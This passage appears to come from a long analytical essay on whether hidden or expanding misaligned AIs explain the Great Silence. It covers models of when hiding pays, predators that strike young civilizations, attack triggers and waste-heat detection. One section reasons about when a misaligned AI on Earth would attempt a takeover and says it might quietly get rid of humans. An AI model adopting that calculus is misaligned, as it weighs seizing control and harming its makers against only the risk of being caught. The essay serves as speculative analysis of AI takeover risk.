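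The AI might also survive without wanting to expand. A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gave the example of wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its reward signal and keeps it at its maximum. Such an AI has no obvious reason to spread to other stars, though it could still do so to protect the signal from the risks of staying in a single star system forever.

Ivliev argues that a second copy in another system is worth having if the chance of a disaster at home, multiplied by the value of surviving it, is greater than the value of the resources needed to make the copy. Those resources are small. A probe of 10 kilograms travelling at a hundredth of light speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which one square kilometre of sunlight near the Earth delivers in about nine hours. Even an AI that wanted only to keep running could therefore find the probe worth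 launching.

Ivliev was responding to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AIs might suppress large-scale expansion if prestige and romance were the main reasons for it. But an AI that doesn't care about prestige could still want to expand as insurance. A few AIs might accept the risk of not expanding, but Popov's argument requires nearly all of them not to expand.

An AI might also be physically unable to travel far from home. Another commenter suggested that the smallest industry able to sustain itself may be too large to fit in a starship, because mining, energy production and recycling all depend on one another. That limit would also have kept the AI's makers from founding colonies, so the AI would explain only the absence of their radio signals.

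### Hiding until nobody can flee

Alternatively, the AI could expand but conceal its expansion, either permanently or only until concealment no longer helped. These two policies have very different drawbacks for the AI, and we should expect to see different things under each.

*Hidden universal expansion*, a post that accompanied a paper on the aestivation hypothesis, argues for temporary hiding. According to the hypothesis, civilizations expand quickly and then go dormant until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. The post admits that this doesn't explain why they would be invisible, since even a dormant civilization should leave machines at work, gathering gas from between the galaxies and stopping stars from drifting away.

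A better reason to hide for a short time, even from victims that can't fight back, is to keep them from escaping. Suppose an expanding civilization immediately starts large engineering works, and we see them a century before it arrives. We might rush to build our own AI, surround the Sun with energy collectors, and launch escape ships at a significant fraction of light speed. The pursuers might never catch the ships, and over billions of years of flight the refugees could develop ways to harm the pursuers. The expanding civilization can prevent this by postponing its visible works until it has surrounded every civilization that might flee.

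The post suggests a delay of years or decades, but the delay needed depends on the probes' speed and their distance from us. Light from a construction site 100 light years away takes 100 years to reach us. Probes travelling at 90 per cent of light speed take 111 years, so waiting 11 years after launching them to start construction would hide the site until they arrive. The delay would need to be 100 years at half light speed and 900 years at a tenth of light speed. For probes crossing from the far side of the Galaxy at a tenth of light speed, it would need to be 900,000 years.

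Commenters doubted that an expander would bother to hide. One argued that speed matters more than stealth, because our best response to an invasion is to settle space as fast as we can, which we should do anyway if we want to settle it at all. Another asked why the invader wouldn't shoot a self-replicating machine at us at nearly light speed, long before we could respond. The post's author answered that the attack also has to be invisible to the next civilization, and that our nuclear weapons might be conspicuous if we fired them in large numbers. Kent had already noted that an attack can expose the attacker.

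Another comment suggested that expanders have more reason to hide far behind the frontier than at it. Settlers at the frontier are racing each other into empty space and gain most from speed, while those far behind it have more to protect. The author didn't see why settlers behind the frontier would need to hide, because once they had surrounded us they could eliminate us quietly and without hurry.

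Temporary hiding explains the Great Silence only if we live after the expander has set out and before it reveals itself, a more basic weakness that the author accepted. Suppose an AI began spreading through the Galaxy at a random moment in the last 5 billion years and needed a million years to surround everyone. The chance that we are living in that million-year period is 1 in 5,000.

### Quiet by design

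An expander might also be hard to see even if it didn't try to hide. Ivliev, an independent researcher, defines a threshold that he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. A civilization passes it when AI-run machines can mine, manufacture and repair themselves away from the home planet, compute for centuries on local energy, and launch probes to other stars. Probes that can make only some of their own parts would be enough, if they carry spares for the rest.

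In Ivliev's example, a civilization launches one small probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe leads to two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. The probes are dormant most of the time, communicate rarely, avoid inhabited planets and use only a little local material. This expansion doesn't require dismantling a planet or surrounding a star, so surveys that look for the waste heat of whole galaxies would miss it.

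This weakens the assumption that expansion must be visible, because an AI could occupy a great deal of space without being conspicuous. A commenter under *Hidden universal expansion* made a similar argument on military grounds. To hold a star system against later arrivals, an expander might need only "a couple thousand tons of observatories & industrial base", since whoever starts building first can win any race to industrialize the system. The rest of the system could stay untouched for as long as the owner wished.

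Ivliev's proposed filter is that no civilization close enough to reach us has passed the threshold. He prefers this explanation to the idea that quiet probes are all around us because it needs no secrecy and no agreement among independent civilizations. Hidden probes would all have to stay below our limits of detection and avoid using resources on a large scale.

His probes are also quiet because their owners want them to serve as archives and observatories that preserve knowledge and survive disasters. An AI that wants as much computing power as possible would have no use for a dormant archive, except to claim a star before a competitor does. It might leave the star alone for a while, but it would lose the computing it could have done with the star's energy in that time.

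### When hiding pays

An illustrative model with invented numbers makes the trade-off clearer. Count all the resources that an AI could ever use as 1, and suppose that it values resources in proportion to their amount. If it expands openly, someone destroys it with probability *v*, so it can expect 1 − *v*. If it hides, it can use only a share *f* of the resources, and someone destroys it with probability *h*. Hiding pays if

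*f*(1 − *h*) > 1 − *v*.

An AI that hides permanently has to keep *f* small, because everything that uses energy gives off waste heat. Suppose it can use 1 per cent of the resources and still has a 1 per cent risk of destruction. The left side is then 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so hiding is the better choice only if the risk of destruction from expanding openly is above 99 per cent.

An AI loses much less by hiding temporarily. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so an AI that leaves it untouched for 10,000 years loses a millionth of the star's lifetime output. The table keeps *h* at 1 per cent and leaves out whatever the AI can use while it waits.

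| How long the AI hides | Share of resources it keeps (*f*) | Hiding pays if the risk of open expansion (*v*) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 99.9999% | 1.0001% |
| 1 million years | 99.99% | 1.01% |
| 1 billion years | 90% | 10.9% |
| 5 billion years | 50% | 50.5% |
| Permanently, using 1% | 1% | 99.01% |

A patient AI should therefore hide for a million years if this makes it even slightly safer. It might hide for a billion years if the danger is serious. The model understates the risk of hiding for long periods, since the chance of discovery in it is the same whether an AI hides for 10,000 years or 5 billion.

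The danger from others is also unlikely to last. Like Kent's dominant predator, an AI that has surrounded or destroyed its rivals has little to fear from being seen. Once *v* falls below the threshold, the AI does better if it stops hiding.

Hanson made a related objection in *Beware general visible prey* (2015). He thought an equilibrium among berserkers would be unstable, because some would occasionally try switching to rapid growth inside a large volume they seemed to control. Many attempts might fail, but competitors would have little chance of stopping a berserker that had grown enough. The makers of the first berserkers might have forgotten to include this strategy, but Hanson thought they were too likely to have included it for the omission to be much of a filter.

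*The Great Filter* gives another reason to expect some part of an expanding civilization to reveal itself. Without faster-than-light travel, distant parts of the civilization can't control each other's behavior, so they should become very different. This is a strong argument against secrecy among living settlers, but a weaker one against secrecy by an AI that copies its goal without error, because copies 50,000 light years apart could follow the same policy without exchanging a message.

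If an older AI already has a watcher at every star, a new AI can hardly avoid discovery even by hiding, so *h* is nearly as high as *v*. If *v* is 99 per cent and *h* is 95 per cent, hiding is better than expanding openly only if the AI can still use more than 20 per cent of the resources, which would be hard to conceal. If *h* equals *v*, hiding is never better. Hidden watchers throughout the galaxy are therefore dangerous for a newcomer but give it little reason to hide. Hiding makes most sense when rivals are strong enough to punish an AI they detect but too far away to detect much.

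### How the final goal changes the result

The model assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much to the AI. This fits the AI that calculates digits of pi, which can always use another computer. Other goals give different answers, because an AI in hiding may achieve a much larger share of its goal than the share of resources it can use.

If the value of resources grows only with their square root, 1 per cent of the resources gives 10 per cent of the value, and permanent hiding is the better choice when *v* is above about 90 per cent. An AI that can do everything it wants with 1 per cent of the resources loses nothing by hiding, so it should hide whenever this is safer than being seen. This might be true of the wireheading AI and of the one that wants few fault reports from a single power grid.

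An AI with such modest needs might still send out backups, or guards to prevent rivals from arising. So the misaligned AI most likely to stay hidden permanently is one that needs almost nothing and greatly fears others. An AI that kills for security fits this description, but such AIs are a small part of the range of misaligned AIs, and the visibility objection still applies to the rest.

Some goals would make an untouched galaxy valuable in itself. A comment under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* describes "the Berzerker's Garden", in which the Galaxy's first lasting civilization wanted both to expand and to preserve nature. It has outposts deep in the crust of every planet, including Earth, and it removes any civilization that is willing and able to transform the Galaxy. It gives up almost nothing by hiding, because it doesn't want the resources it leaves alone. Hanson allows in *Our Future*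 that a few civilizations may have expanded quietly for this reason, but he thinks they are rare.

An AI could acquire the same goal by mistake. Engineers who train a system to protect wildlife might get one that treats every new industry as a threat, on Earth and elsewhere. Such a system would be misaligned and would have no reason to stop hiding after defeating its rivals. But an explanation that relies on it works only if someone made this specific, rather unusual mistake before any resource-seeking AI took over the Galaxy.

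Whether an AI hides also depends on how patient it is. An AI that halves the value of a result for every thousand years of delay would see almost no value in a result that took a million years. It would hide only from a danger close enough to act soon. If training tends to produce impatient AIs, even temporary hiding would be less common than the table suggests.

### Fear of an older AI on Earth

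If older AIs may be hiding nearby, a new AI on Earth has to consider what they would do to it. Some writers find this reassuring because they think an older and much stronger AI could notice a hostile takeover. They argue that the new AI would do better to cooperate with humans and stay on Earth, since it could gain only finite resources from a takeover but might lose everything.

The argument overstates the loss. An AI that is destroyed loses only what it would otherwise have had, which is also finite. Suppose that cooperating with humans gets an AI a thousandth of what it wants, while a successful takeover gets it everything. It should cooperate only if it thinks an attempted takeover has more than a 99.9 per cent chance of leading to its destruction. An AI that gets 90 per cent of what it wants by cooperating should cooperate if that chance is above 10 per cent. The risk of destruction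 therefore mainly deters AIs that have little to gain from a takeover.

Even if fear of an older AI kept a misaligned AI from expanding openly, humans might not be safe. People who would switch the new AI off are a danger on its own planet, whereas the older AI may not exist. If the new AI fears discovery, it has a reason to get rid of us quietly. A critic of the argument noted that our wars and radio traffic already make so much noise that a takeover might not stand out. The older AI might also object only to expansion into space, not to a takeover of Earth.

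The argument also makes it hard to explain where the feared AI came from. If fear kept every AI at home, none would have spread far enough to punish others, except perhaps its neighbours. At least one must have ignored the danger, and a new AI might do the same. The argument is consistent if the first AI in the region expanded without fear and now restrains all the others, but the new AI would have to believe this without having seen it.

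One proposal is to use the uncertainty by broadcasting a warning that the Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. The broadcast would advise any listeners not to run a program or build a machine that they receive from us, to guard against the radio predator that turchin described, which spreads by sending copies of itself as messages. No later signal from the Earth could overtake the warning. If listeners heeded it, the AI would find it harder to expand, so a takeover would be worth less to it.

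The warning could include a request that listeners treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which might give a misaligned AI a reason to keep humans alive. The broadcast would use existing transmitters, such as those of NASA's Deep Space Network, and would be aimed partly at the Andromeda galaxy. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so the AI would have to wait 5 million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody there was listening. Supporters compare the broadcast to a man shouting from a window that Jack is about to kill him. The man doesn't know whether the police are outside, but he hopes that Jack doesn't know either.

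Critics replied that a signal is very unlikely to reach anyone, given the distances and the energy required, and that the money would save lives if we spent it on the world's poorest people. They also argued that the broadcast adds nothing, because any older civilizations with probes near the Earth already know about our AI and probably faced the same danger long ago. Supporters answered that nearby aliens may not know how reckless we will be, and that some civilizations may have stopped before building AI and assumed that everyone else would too. *Our Future* casts doubt on the threat itself, since Hanson is sceptical that civilizations often conquer others through malicious messages.

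The proposal could also alert someone dangerous. Its supporters think this risk is small, because the Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion* argued that a message matters mainly if a hostile expander is near but hasn't arrived, because it may then hide more carefully and cut off our escape. A message changes little if the expander is already here or is too far away to hear us in time. The commenter thought it unlikely that a fast expander would be near but not yet here, and put the chance at about 3 per cent for one moving at 99 per cent of light speed.

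The warning would also influence the AI only if the AI believed someone might receive it and act on it. The AI could study the same empty sky we do, probably with better instruments, and might conclude that nobody is there.

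## Whether a hidden AI would attack young civilizations, and why Earth survives

A hidden older AI would have to decide what to do about planets like ours, where somebody may soon build a competitor. If it had destroyed every such planet early, we wouldn't be here. Anyone who proposes a hidden predator therefore has to explain both why it would attack and why it hasn't attacked us.

### The case for striking early

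The economist Wim Naudé, in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argued that any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an AI, and that it would threaten our existence even if we had learned to control our own AI. He reasoned that the Earth is probably typical, so if AI here will improve itself, overtake its makers and spread through the Galaxy, AI on older planets has probably already done so. This inference depends on the forecast for AI on Earth being correct.

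To show that such an AI would attack, Naudé built a simple game on the dark forest's premises about unknown intentions and sudden leaps in technology. Earth broadcasts, and aliens near Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light years away, can reply, stay silent or strike. Every outcome is worth zero to both sides except a strike, which destroys Earth and benefits the aliens by removing a possible future threat. Striking is the aliens' best move, both in this game and in a second version where Earth can strike them if they do nothing.

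The first result follows from the payoffs, because striking is the only move that gains the aliens anything and it has no downside for them. If an attack did them more harm than good, they would leave us alone. The second result is more robust, but it assumes that Earth could destroy the aliens immediately, which it can't. Neither version includes any benefit from a living Earth or a third party who might notice the attack.

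The better argument for an early strike is that AI could make a civilization dangerous faster than distant observers can react, as William Lane points out in *Self-Preservation and Information*. Observers 100 light years away would receive our broadcasts from the 2020s a century late, and their response would take at least another century to reach us. They can't know what we will have built by then. Lane adds that a very long-lived agent might treat a danger a million years off as seriously as we treat one a century off.

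Delay also makes the attack harder. One attack can destroy a civilization that lives on one planet, but if that civilization's AI launches probes at half light speed, a century later they could be at any of more than a thousand stars. The victims might also flee. The mailing-list post *low profile* describes a scenario in which people fear that their radio signals have triggered berserkers. They leave at the highest speed they can manage and disguise their messages home as cosmic background noise, which would make them harder to hunt.

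Even a civilization that never becomes powerful could threaten the predator by revealing its location to one that is. Lane notes that it might do this by accident, much like Kent's noisy neighbours, or broadcast the location deliberately as a weapon. The predator can never be sure that nobody stronger is listening, since a rival could arrive from another galaxy.

### What a living civilization is worth

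Lane doesn't conclude that a predator would attack at once. His "dual-goals hypothesis" starts from two instrumental goals that almost any intelligent agent should have, to preserve itself and to gather resources. He argues that an advanced civilization would preserve itself by removing serious threats. It would gather information from other stars, since information weighs almost nothing and hauling matter between stars takes more resources than producing the same goods at home.

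A young civilization is both a threat and a source of information. Lane gives Velcro as an example of what a stranger might learn from us. Its inventor got the idea from burrs that stuck to his socks, and on a planet without hooked seeds, it might never occur to anyone. Lane compares a civilization to a well that keeps producing, because new art, science and history appear for as long as it lives.

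We can put the two goals into one rule. Let *L* be what the predator would lose if a rival escaped, *b* the chance per year that one escapes despite the predator's watch, and *i* the value of a year's information. If an attack would cost the same next year, waiting is better as long as

*i* > *bL*.

If a year of observation is worth a billionth of *L*, the predator should strike once the yearly risk of escape passes one in a billion. That risk is practically zero for a planet of bacteria or dinosaurs, but it may not be for a species with rockets and advanced computers. A predator that follows this rule would leave a living planet alone for billions of years, then destroy its inhabitants soon after they became capable of building a rival.

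The rule depends on *i*, and a misaligned AI may put little value on inventions such as Velcro. Lane's argument about transport costs fits a civilization that stays at home, but an AI that calculates digits of pi can copy itself to another star and use the matter there. The information it would want from us is mostly strategic, such as how young civilizations come to build AIs and how quickly. Each additional civilization it studies should add less of this information. If the value of studying the *n*th civilization is proportional to 1/*n*, the ten-thousandth is worth a ten-thousandth of the first. Lane would answer that planets differ too much in geology, biology and culture for the value to fall this way.

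If *i* is close to zero, an early attack looks better. A predator that spares harmless bacteria has to watch their planet for billions of years and notice when their descendants become dangerous. Wrecking the biosphere early, and again if it recovers, may be less work. A predator that kills for security and isn't curious therefore has a weaker reason to wait than Lane's does. It might still wait if attacks are likely to reveal it, or if so few planets with life ever produce a technological species that watching them all takes less work than attacking them all.

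### Disabling and bargaining

A hidden AI could also stop a rival without killing it. Lane expects a hidden observer to monitor our most advanced weapons and to take control of them if it can do so without open hostility. It could also sabotage rocket launches or ruin the training of powerful AIs. Sabotage would let the predator keep collecting information from the civilization, but it would have to intervene again whenever engineers tried again, and a long run of unexplained failures would make them suspicious. So far nobody seems to be stopping us, since our spacecraft have traveled beyond the planets and our computers improve every year.

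A predator could also ask for restraint. In the blog post *UFOs*, Robin Hanson imagines that UFOs are aliens who live nearby, forbid aggressive expansion, and want us to obey voluntarily because we admire them. They therefore show us brief, impressive glimpses that reveal neither their technology nor their bases. Hanson calls the story plausible, but this strategy is risky for anyone whose safety depends on secrecy. Lane argues that if we knew we had observers, we would try to find out where they came from, copy their technology and interfere with their work. Our culture would also change in response to theirs, so they would learn less from it.

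An agreement with humans might not bind an AI that later escapes human control. The predator would have to enforce the agreement against that AI directly, so it would have little need for our consent.

Naudé doubts that AIs would be so hostile to one another. He cites a suggestion by Gale and colleagues that AIs may prefer to collaborate or keep apart, since they did not go through the evolution that made humans suspicious. That is a good reason not to imagine AIs as human hunters, but two AIs that want the same star still have a motive to fight, whatever their ancestry. Whether they do depends on how much they would lose by fighting and whether either can trust the other to keep a deal.

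### Probes that wait nearby

Watching is safe for the predator only if it can act quickly when the danger grows, which favours keeping a probe in the same planetary system. Lane notes that such a probe could take physical samples, listen to communications too weak to hear from another star, and respond without waiting years for instructions. It would need authority to attack on its own. The main risk is that its targets find it, but Lane thinks its capture would do its makers little harm unless it revealed where they live.

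Lane's proposed system has two layers. First-order probes settle at lifeless places across the Galaxy, and each watches the planets within 100 light years. When a planet looks promising, the nearest first-order probe sends a second-order probe to study it closely. Lane starts with 50 probes that build ten more each and says three rounds of copying would be enough to cover the Galaxy's disc. That gives about 55,000 probes, but covering the disc with even a single layer of spheres 100 light years in radius would take over 200,000, so the system needs at least one more round. The extra round barely affects the timetable. At an average of a hundredth of light speed, probes from the centre reach the edge in 5 million years.

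Speed matters more for the second layer. Lane lists complex life, seasonal farming and industry as signs that might prompt a closer look. If a first-order probe 100 light years away detected our factories and sent a second-order probe at a hundredth of light speed, it would arrive about 10,100 years after the factories appeared. By then we might have spread to other stars. Lane says the second-order probe should ideally leave before a technological civilization arises, and at this speed it has to. If complex life is enough to attract a second-order probe, one has had hundreds of millions of years to reach Earth.

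In Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Sentinel", aliens leave a device on the Moon, where only a species capable of spaceflight will disturb it. Clarke's device just reports its discovery, but a predator could use a similar one to trigger an attack. Its location would determine how advanced a species must be to set it off. A species would reach a device on the Moon much earlier than one at the edge of the solar system.

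### The Earth as a counterexample

All of this has to fit the fact that Earth is full of life. Sandberg and Armstrong's *Hunters in the dark* (2013), an astronomy conference poster, uses game theory to analyse the deadly-probe scenario and argues that even slow berserkers should have destroyed us by now.

Their conclusion is hard to escape because even probes as slow as Voyager could have crossed the Galaxy twice since the Earth formed. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) estimates that probes travelling close to light speed could fill the Galaxy in 150,000 years. The berserkers could have set out recently, but that would not explain the billions of years of silence before then.

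They might also have missed us. Naudé mentions a model by Galera and colleagues in which settlement spreads unevenly and leaves huge empty regions, with the Earth in the galactic equivalent of Siberia or the Sahara. Settlers might well ignore such a region, but a predator that kills for security has more reason to visit it, because new rivals can grow there.

Repeated visits make it even less likely that Earth survived by luck. Suppose predators checked Earth once every million years over the past 2 billion years, with a 99% chance of overlooking its life each time. The chance of surviving all 2,000 checks would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 540 million.

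So if berserkers exist and can reach us, whatever would trigger an attack must either not have happened yet or have happened too recently for them to have responded.

### What sets off the attack

Each possible trigger has a date on which the Earth first met it. If an attacker is at distance *d* and travels at speed *v*, the sign takes *d*/*c* to reach it, where *c* is the speed of light, and the attacker then takes *d*/*v* to reach us. The total delay is

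*t* = *d*/*c* + *d*/*v*.

Earth has been sending strong radio transmissions for about 90 years. For an attacker that responds to them at a tenth of light speed, each light year of distance adds 1 year for the signal and 10 for the flight. It could have arrived by now only if it started within 90/11, or about 8, light years of Earth. At half light speed, each light year adds 3 years, and the limit is 30 light years. Even at almost light speed, the attacker would have to start within 45 light years. The table applies the same calculation to other triggers.

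| What triggers the attack | How long the Earth has shown it | Furthest attacker that could be here by now, at 10% of light speed | At 50% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in the air | over 2 billion years | anywhere in the Galaxy | anywhere in the Galaxy |
| Farming | about 10,000 years | 900 light years | 3,300 light years |
| Industrial pollution | about 200 years | 18 light years | 67 light years |
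| Strong radio | about 90 years | 8 light years | 30 light years |
| An AI that can build its own interstellar probes | not yet | none | none |

These distances are upper limits, because they apply only if the attacker notices the sign immediately and leaves at once. The first farms in particular covered too little land to stand out from far away.

Our survival is strong evidence against predators that respond to oxygen, since searching for it wouldn't be difficult for them. Human astronomers have identified carbon-bearing molecules in the atmosphere of a planet 124 light years away. This shows that the chemistry of an atmosphere can be detected at such distances, though it isn't a detection of life.

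Radio, the trigger for Benford's probes, is a much weaker test. Only three other star systems, apart from a few brown dwarfs, lie within 8 light years of the Sun, and roughly 300 stars lie within 30 light years. Lane's first-order probes could be as far as 100 light years away. If one left for the Earth on detecting our radio signals from that distance, it would arrive around the year 2240 at half light speed, or after 3000 at a tenth of light speed.

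Earth's survival is a stricter test if predators occupy every neighbouring star. A predator from Proxima Centauri travelling faster than about 5 per cent of light speed would have reached Earth by now. Naudé's hypothetical aliens live there, and their strike would have arrived in the early 1980s if it travelled at a tenth of light speed.

A probe already in the solar system would face no such delay, so one that attacks promptly at the first strong radio signals would have attacked long ago. If a probe is here, either radio doesn't trigger it or it can't attack.

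Nobody has yet tested a model of a predator that waits for advanced AI. To stop new AIs, such a predator would need a machine in the solar system, or very near it, before the AI appears. The heat from all the computers on Earth is about a millionth of the sunlight that the planet absorbs, so distant observers have little chance of noticing that an AI has become dangerous until it builds something large. If observers 100 light years away saw our AI launch its first probes and immediately set out at half light speed, they would arrive 300 years after the launch. By then the AI's own probes, if equally fast, could be 150 light years from home.

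This trigger is compatible with a quiet sky. Civilizations could broadcast for a century or two before they built a dangerous AI, but Lane points out that this is a short time by cosmic standards, so we would be unlikely to detect their broadcasts.

### Survivors who ask why they survived

Earth's survival may be less surprising than it looks, because observers can exist only on planets that survived. This is called an observation selection effect. In the example with 2,000 checks, only one living planet in 540 million survives. If each of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars had started with one living planet, about 190 would still be alive. Any astronomers would live on those 190, so all of them would find that their own planet had escaped.

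So multiplying the chances doesn't refute such predators, but our survival may still be evidence against them. Suppose we compare a galaxy that has predators with one that has none, where all 100 billion planets stay alive. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, our existence counts against the predators by 540 million to one. On a rival approach, we take it as given that some observers exist and consider only what they should expect to see. Observers in either galaxy should expect to find themselves on a living planet, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

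Selection effects explain much less of Earth's survival if observers exist before the trigger for an attack. People existed before strong radio transmissions began, and they could have predicted what a nearby berserker would do. If waiting probes destroyed civilizations at a steady rate, on average ten years after their first strong signals, the chance of lasting 90 years would be *e*<sup>−9</sup>, or about 1 in 8,000. Most people who lived in a radio age under such a threat would live near its beginning. We are 90 years into ours, which is evidence against the threat even though nobody would survive to report the opposite result.

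The self-indication assumption also favours late triggers over early ones, because late triggers let more civilizations reach our stage. This can change which predator we think most likely, if there is one. But the assumption doesn't favour a galaxy with a predator over one with no predator and just as many young civilizations, although the galaxy without a predator would need another reason why none of those civilizations has spread.

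### What grabby aliens can excuse

The grabby aliens model is the most developed use of a selection effect in this area. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues assumed that intelligent life needs several very unlikely evolutionary steps in a row. If *n* steps are hard, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>*n*</sup>. With six hard steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, times as likely to produce a civilization.

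On this reasoning, we are very early. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of civilizations would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for longer than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations fill the universe, which sets a deadline for others to appear.

Since we couldn't have evolved in space that grabby civilizations held, the model can excuse the absence of open expanders from our neighbourhood.

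The grabby aliens model can't explain why a hidden predator hasn't attacked us, because grabby civilizations are by definition visible and intolerant of newcomers. Hanson and colleagues say explicitly that their assumptions exclude the "zoo" hypothesis, in which aliens watch us without interfering. A hidden AI that lets life evolve and then kills it doesn't explain why humanity appeared so early, unless the AI also later prevents new life from arising on planets. Our early appearance may not need explaining, though, since we don't know whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support intelligent life.

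The model also casts doubt on the claim that our Galaxy was crowded with civilizations before a predator silenced them. Hanson and colleagues estimate that even one other quiet civilization would have existed in our Galaxy only if quiet civilizations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. For 10,000 to have existed, the ratio would have to be over 100 million to one. Lane finds it hard to imagine that we are the Galaxy's first spacefaring civilization because life seems likely to be common, but the hard steps give reason to doubt that it is.

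Hanson and colleagues assume that quiet civilizations don't stop others from becoming grabby, but a hidden AI would stop them. If the AI destroys each civilization just before it can expand, the transition from quiet to grabby would be extremely rare, and the ratio of 100 million to one would reflect how few civilizations escape the AI. This makes the two ideas compatible, but only by adding the predator to the model, so the model's success with other facts can't count as support for the predator.

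### Prediction or rescue

A hypothesis isn't worth much if its defenders can move the date of the attack whenever a prediction fails. Predators that kill all life should have reached Earth long ago, so defenders can say that radio triggers the attack instead. If a century of radio brings no attack, they can say that AI will trigger it, and after that some later technology.

The AI trigger is easier to defend than this history suggests, because it follows from the motive of a predator that kills for security. Only a civilization that can spread or build a rival AI threatens such a predator. The rule that compared information with risk gives the same answer without relying on our survival as evidence. Lane supposes that one advanced civilization dominates each region and that any successor would have the same goals and behave the same way, so his version doesn't require many species to agree.

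Still, our survival should make us think predators less likely, even if it was reasonable beforehand to expect them to wait for a late trigger such as AI. Suppose we start with a 10 per cent chance that a predator has a machine waiting in the solar system, and we think the machine is equally likely to respond to life, radio or AI. A machine that responded to life or radio would already have killed us. That leaves 3.3 per cent for a predator waiting for AI and 90 per cent for no predator, so the chance of a predator falls to 3.3/93.3, or about 3.6 per cent. If we had good reason beforehand to think that 80 per cent of such predators would wait for AI, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Claiming afterwards that every predator would have waited for AI would keep the chance at 10 per cent, but only by adjusting the hypothesis to fit our survival.

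How much the late trigger can save therefore depends on the strength of the case for waiting, which relies on information being valuable or attacks being risky. That case is fairly good for a curious predator like Lane's, but weaker for a typical misaligned AI, which may have little to learn from us and could have prevented our evolution with little effort.

The trigger for an attack also has to be specific. Lane says the predator would end the threat once its target had advanced too far, but that is consistent with our being alive at any date. It would be more useful to predict that a waiting probe attacks when someone on Earth launches the first self-replicating spacecraft. That prediction would be wrong if several such craft left the solar system and nothing happened.

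The choice of trigger also matters for policy. Naudé recommends developing AI faster as a precaution, because we may need it to detect and resist an alien AI. He also suggests that radio silence may be wise. Both make some sense against a distant hunter that has not yet heard us. But if a probe is already here and waiting for us to develop AI, radio silence would not hide us, and faster development would bring the attack forward.

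## What a hidden AI predator would leave to observe

The existence of life on Earth doesn't rule out a predator that waits for a species to build dangerous AI, but such a predator has to keep machines running while it waits, and running machines give off heat. How much we could observe depends on what the predator does after dealing with its rivals. It might consume everything, shut down, hide forever, or hide until it is ready to expand in the open.

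### Four predators and their traces

An AI that maximizes its computing power would surround stars with solar collectors until little starlight escaped. Astronomers call such a swarm of separate collectors a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A galaxy full of them would look dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. We have to look for such an AI in other galaxies, because one in ours would have taken the Sun and the Earth too.

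A machine that kills and then shuts down would leave the stars unchanged. It might leave ruins on some planets and dead probes in many systems, possibly including ours. But it couldn't silence anyone who evolved after it shut down. If a new civilization appears in the Galaxy every hundred years, a predator that stopped 100 million years ago would have missed a million of them, and by Hart's reasoning one should have spread through it by now. This version explains the silence only if the machine stopped within the last few million years. If it left something switched on to wake it, it belongs with the predators that hide.

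A predator that hides permanently would keep a few small, cool machines at each star and build nothing large. Distant galaxies and nearby stars would look natural, and Earth's history would be ordinary until the day of the attack.

If the predator hides until it is ready, our Galaxy would look the same today, but we should expect other galaxies to look different. Suppose such AIs arose at random times over the past 5 billion years and each hid for 100 million years. Only one in 50 would still be hiding, and the galaxies of the other 49 would glow in the infrared.

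| Version | Distant galaxies | Nearby stars | Solar system | Earth's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumes everything | Some are dim in visible light and bright in the infrared | Surrounded by collectors, if it is in our Galaxy | Dismantled | Ends when the machines arrive |
| Kills, then shuts down | Natural | Natural, perhaps with ruins on planets | Dead probes, probably buried | No attack, or an old one that life survived |
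| Hides permanently | Natural | Natural, with too little extra heat to notice | A few working machines | Ordinary until something triggers an attack |
| Hides until ready | Most of those with such an AI glow in the infrared | Natural for now | Working machines, perhaps with stores of material | Ordinary until the AI stops hiding |

### The heat that a machine can't keep

Energy doesn't disappear when a machine uses it. A computer turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and if the heat can't leave, the computer gets hotter until it fails. In space the only practical way to lose heat for long periods is to radiate it. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, write the balance as

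α + ε = γ + ν′,

with every term a share of the starlight available. Here α is the starlight that the machines collect and ε is energy from other sources, such as nuclear fuel. On the other side, γ is the energy they radiate as heat and ν′ is what they get rid of in other ways, for example as radio beams. If ε and ν′ are small, the waste heat equals the starlight collected.

A predator can therefore hide its heat only by using less energy, by making the heat harder to detect, or by sending it where nobody is looking. Cooling the radiator makes the heat harder to detect, because the radiation moves to longer wavelengths, but the radiator has to grow. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the size. A sphere of radius *R* and temperature *T* radiates

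*L* = 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴,

where σ is 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Halving the temperature means that every square metre radiates a sixteenth as much, so the sphere needs 16 times the area and four times the radius.

Suppose an AI uses all of the Sun's output, 3.83 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and radiates it at 300 kelvin, about room temperature:

1. Each square metre radiates 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> × 300⁴ = 459 watts.
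2. The radiator needs 3.83 × 10<sup>26</sup> / 459 = 8.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> square metres.
3. A sphere with that area has a radius of 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres, or 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

The table repeats the calculation for colder radiators. The last column gives the mass if a square metre of radiator weighs one kilogram.

| Temperature (kelvin) | Brightest wavelength (thousandths of a millimetre) | Radius (Earth-Sun distances) | Mass (Earths) |
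|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.14 |
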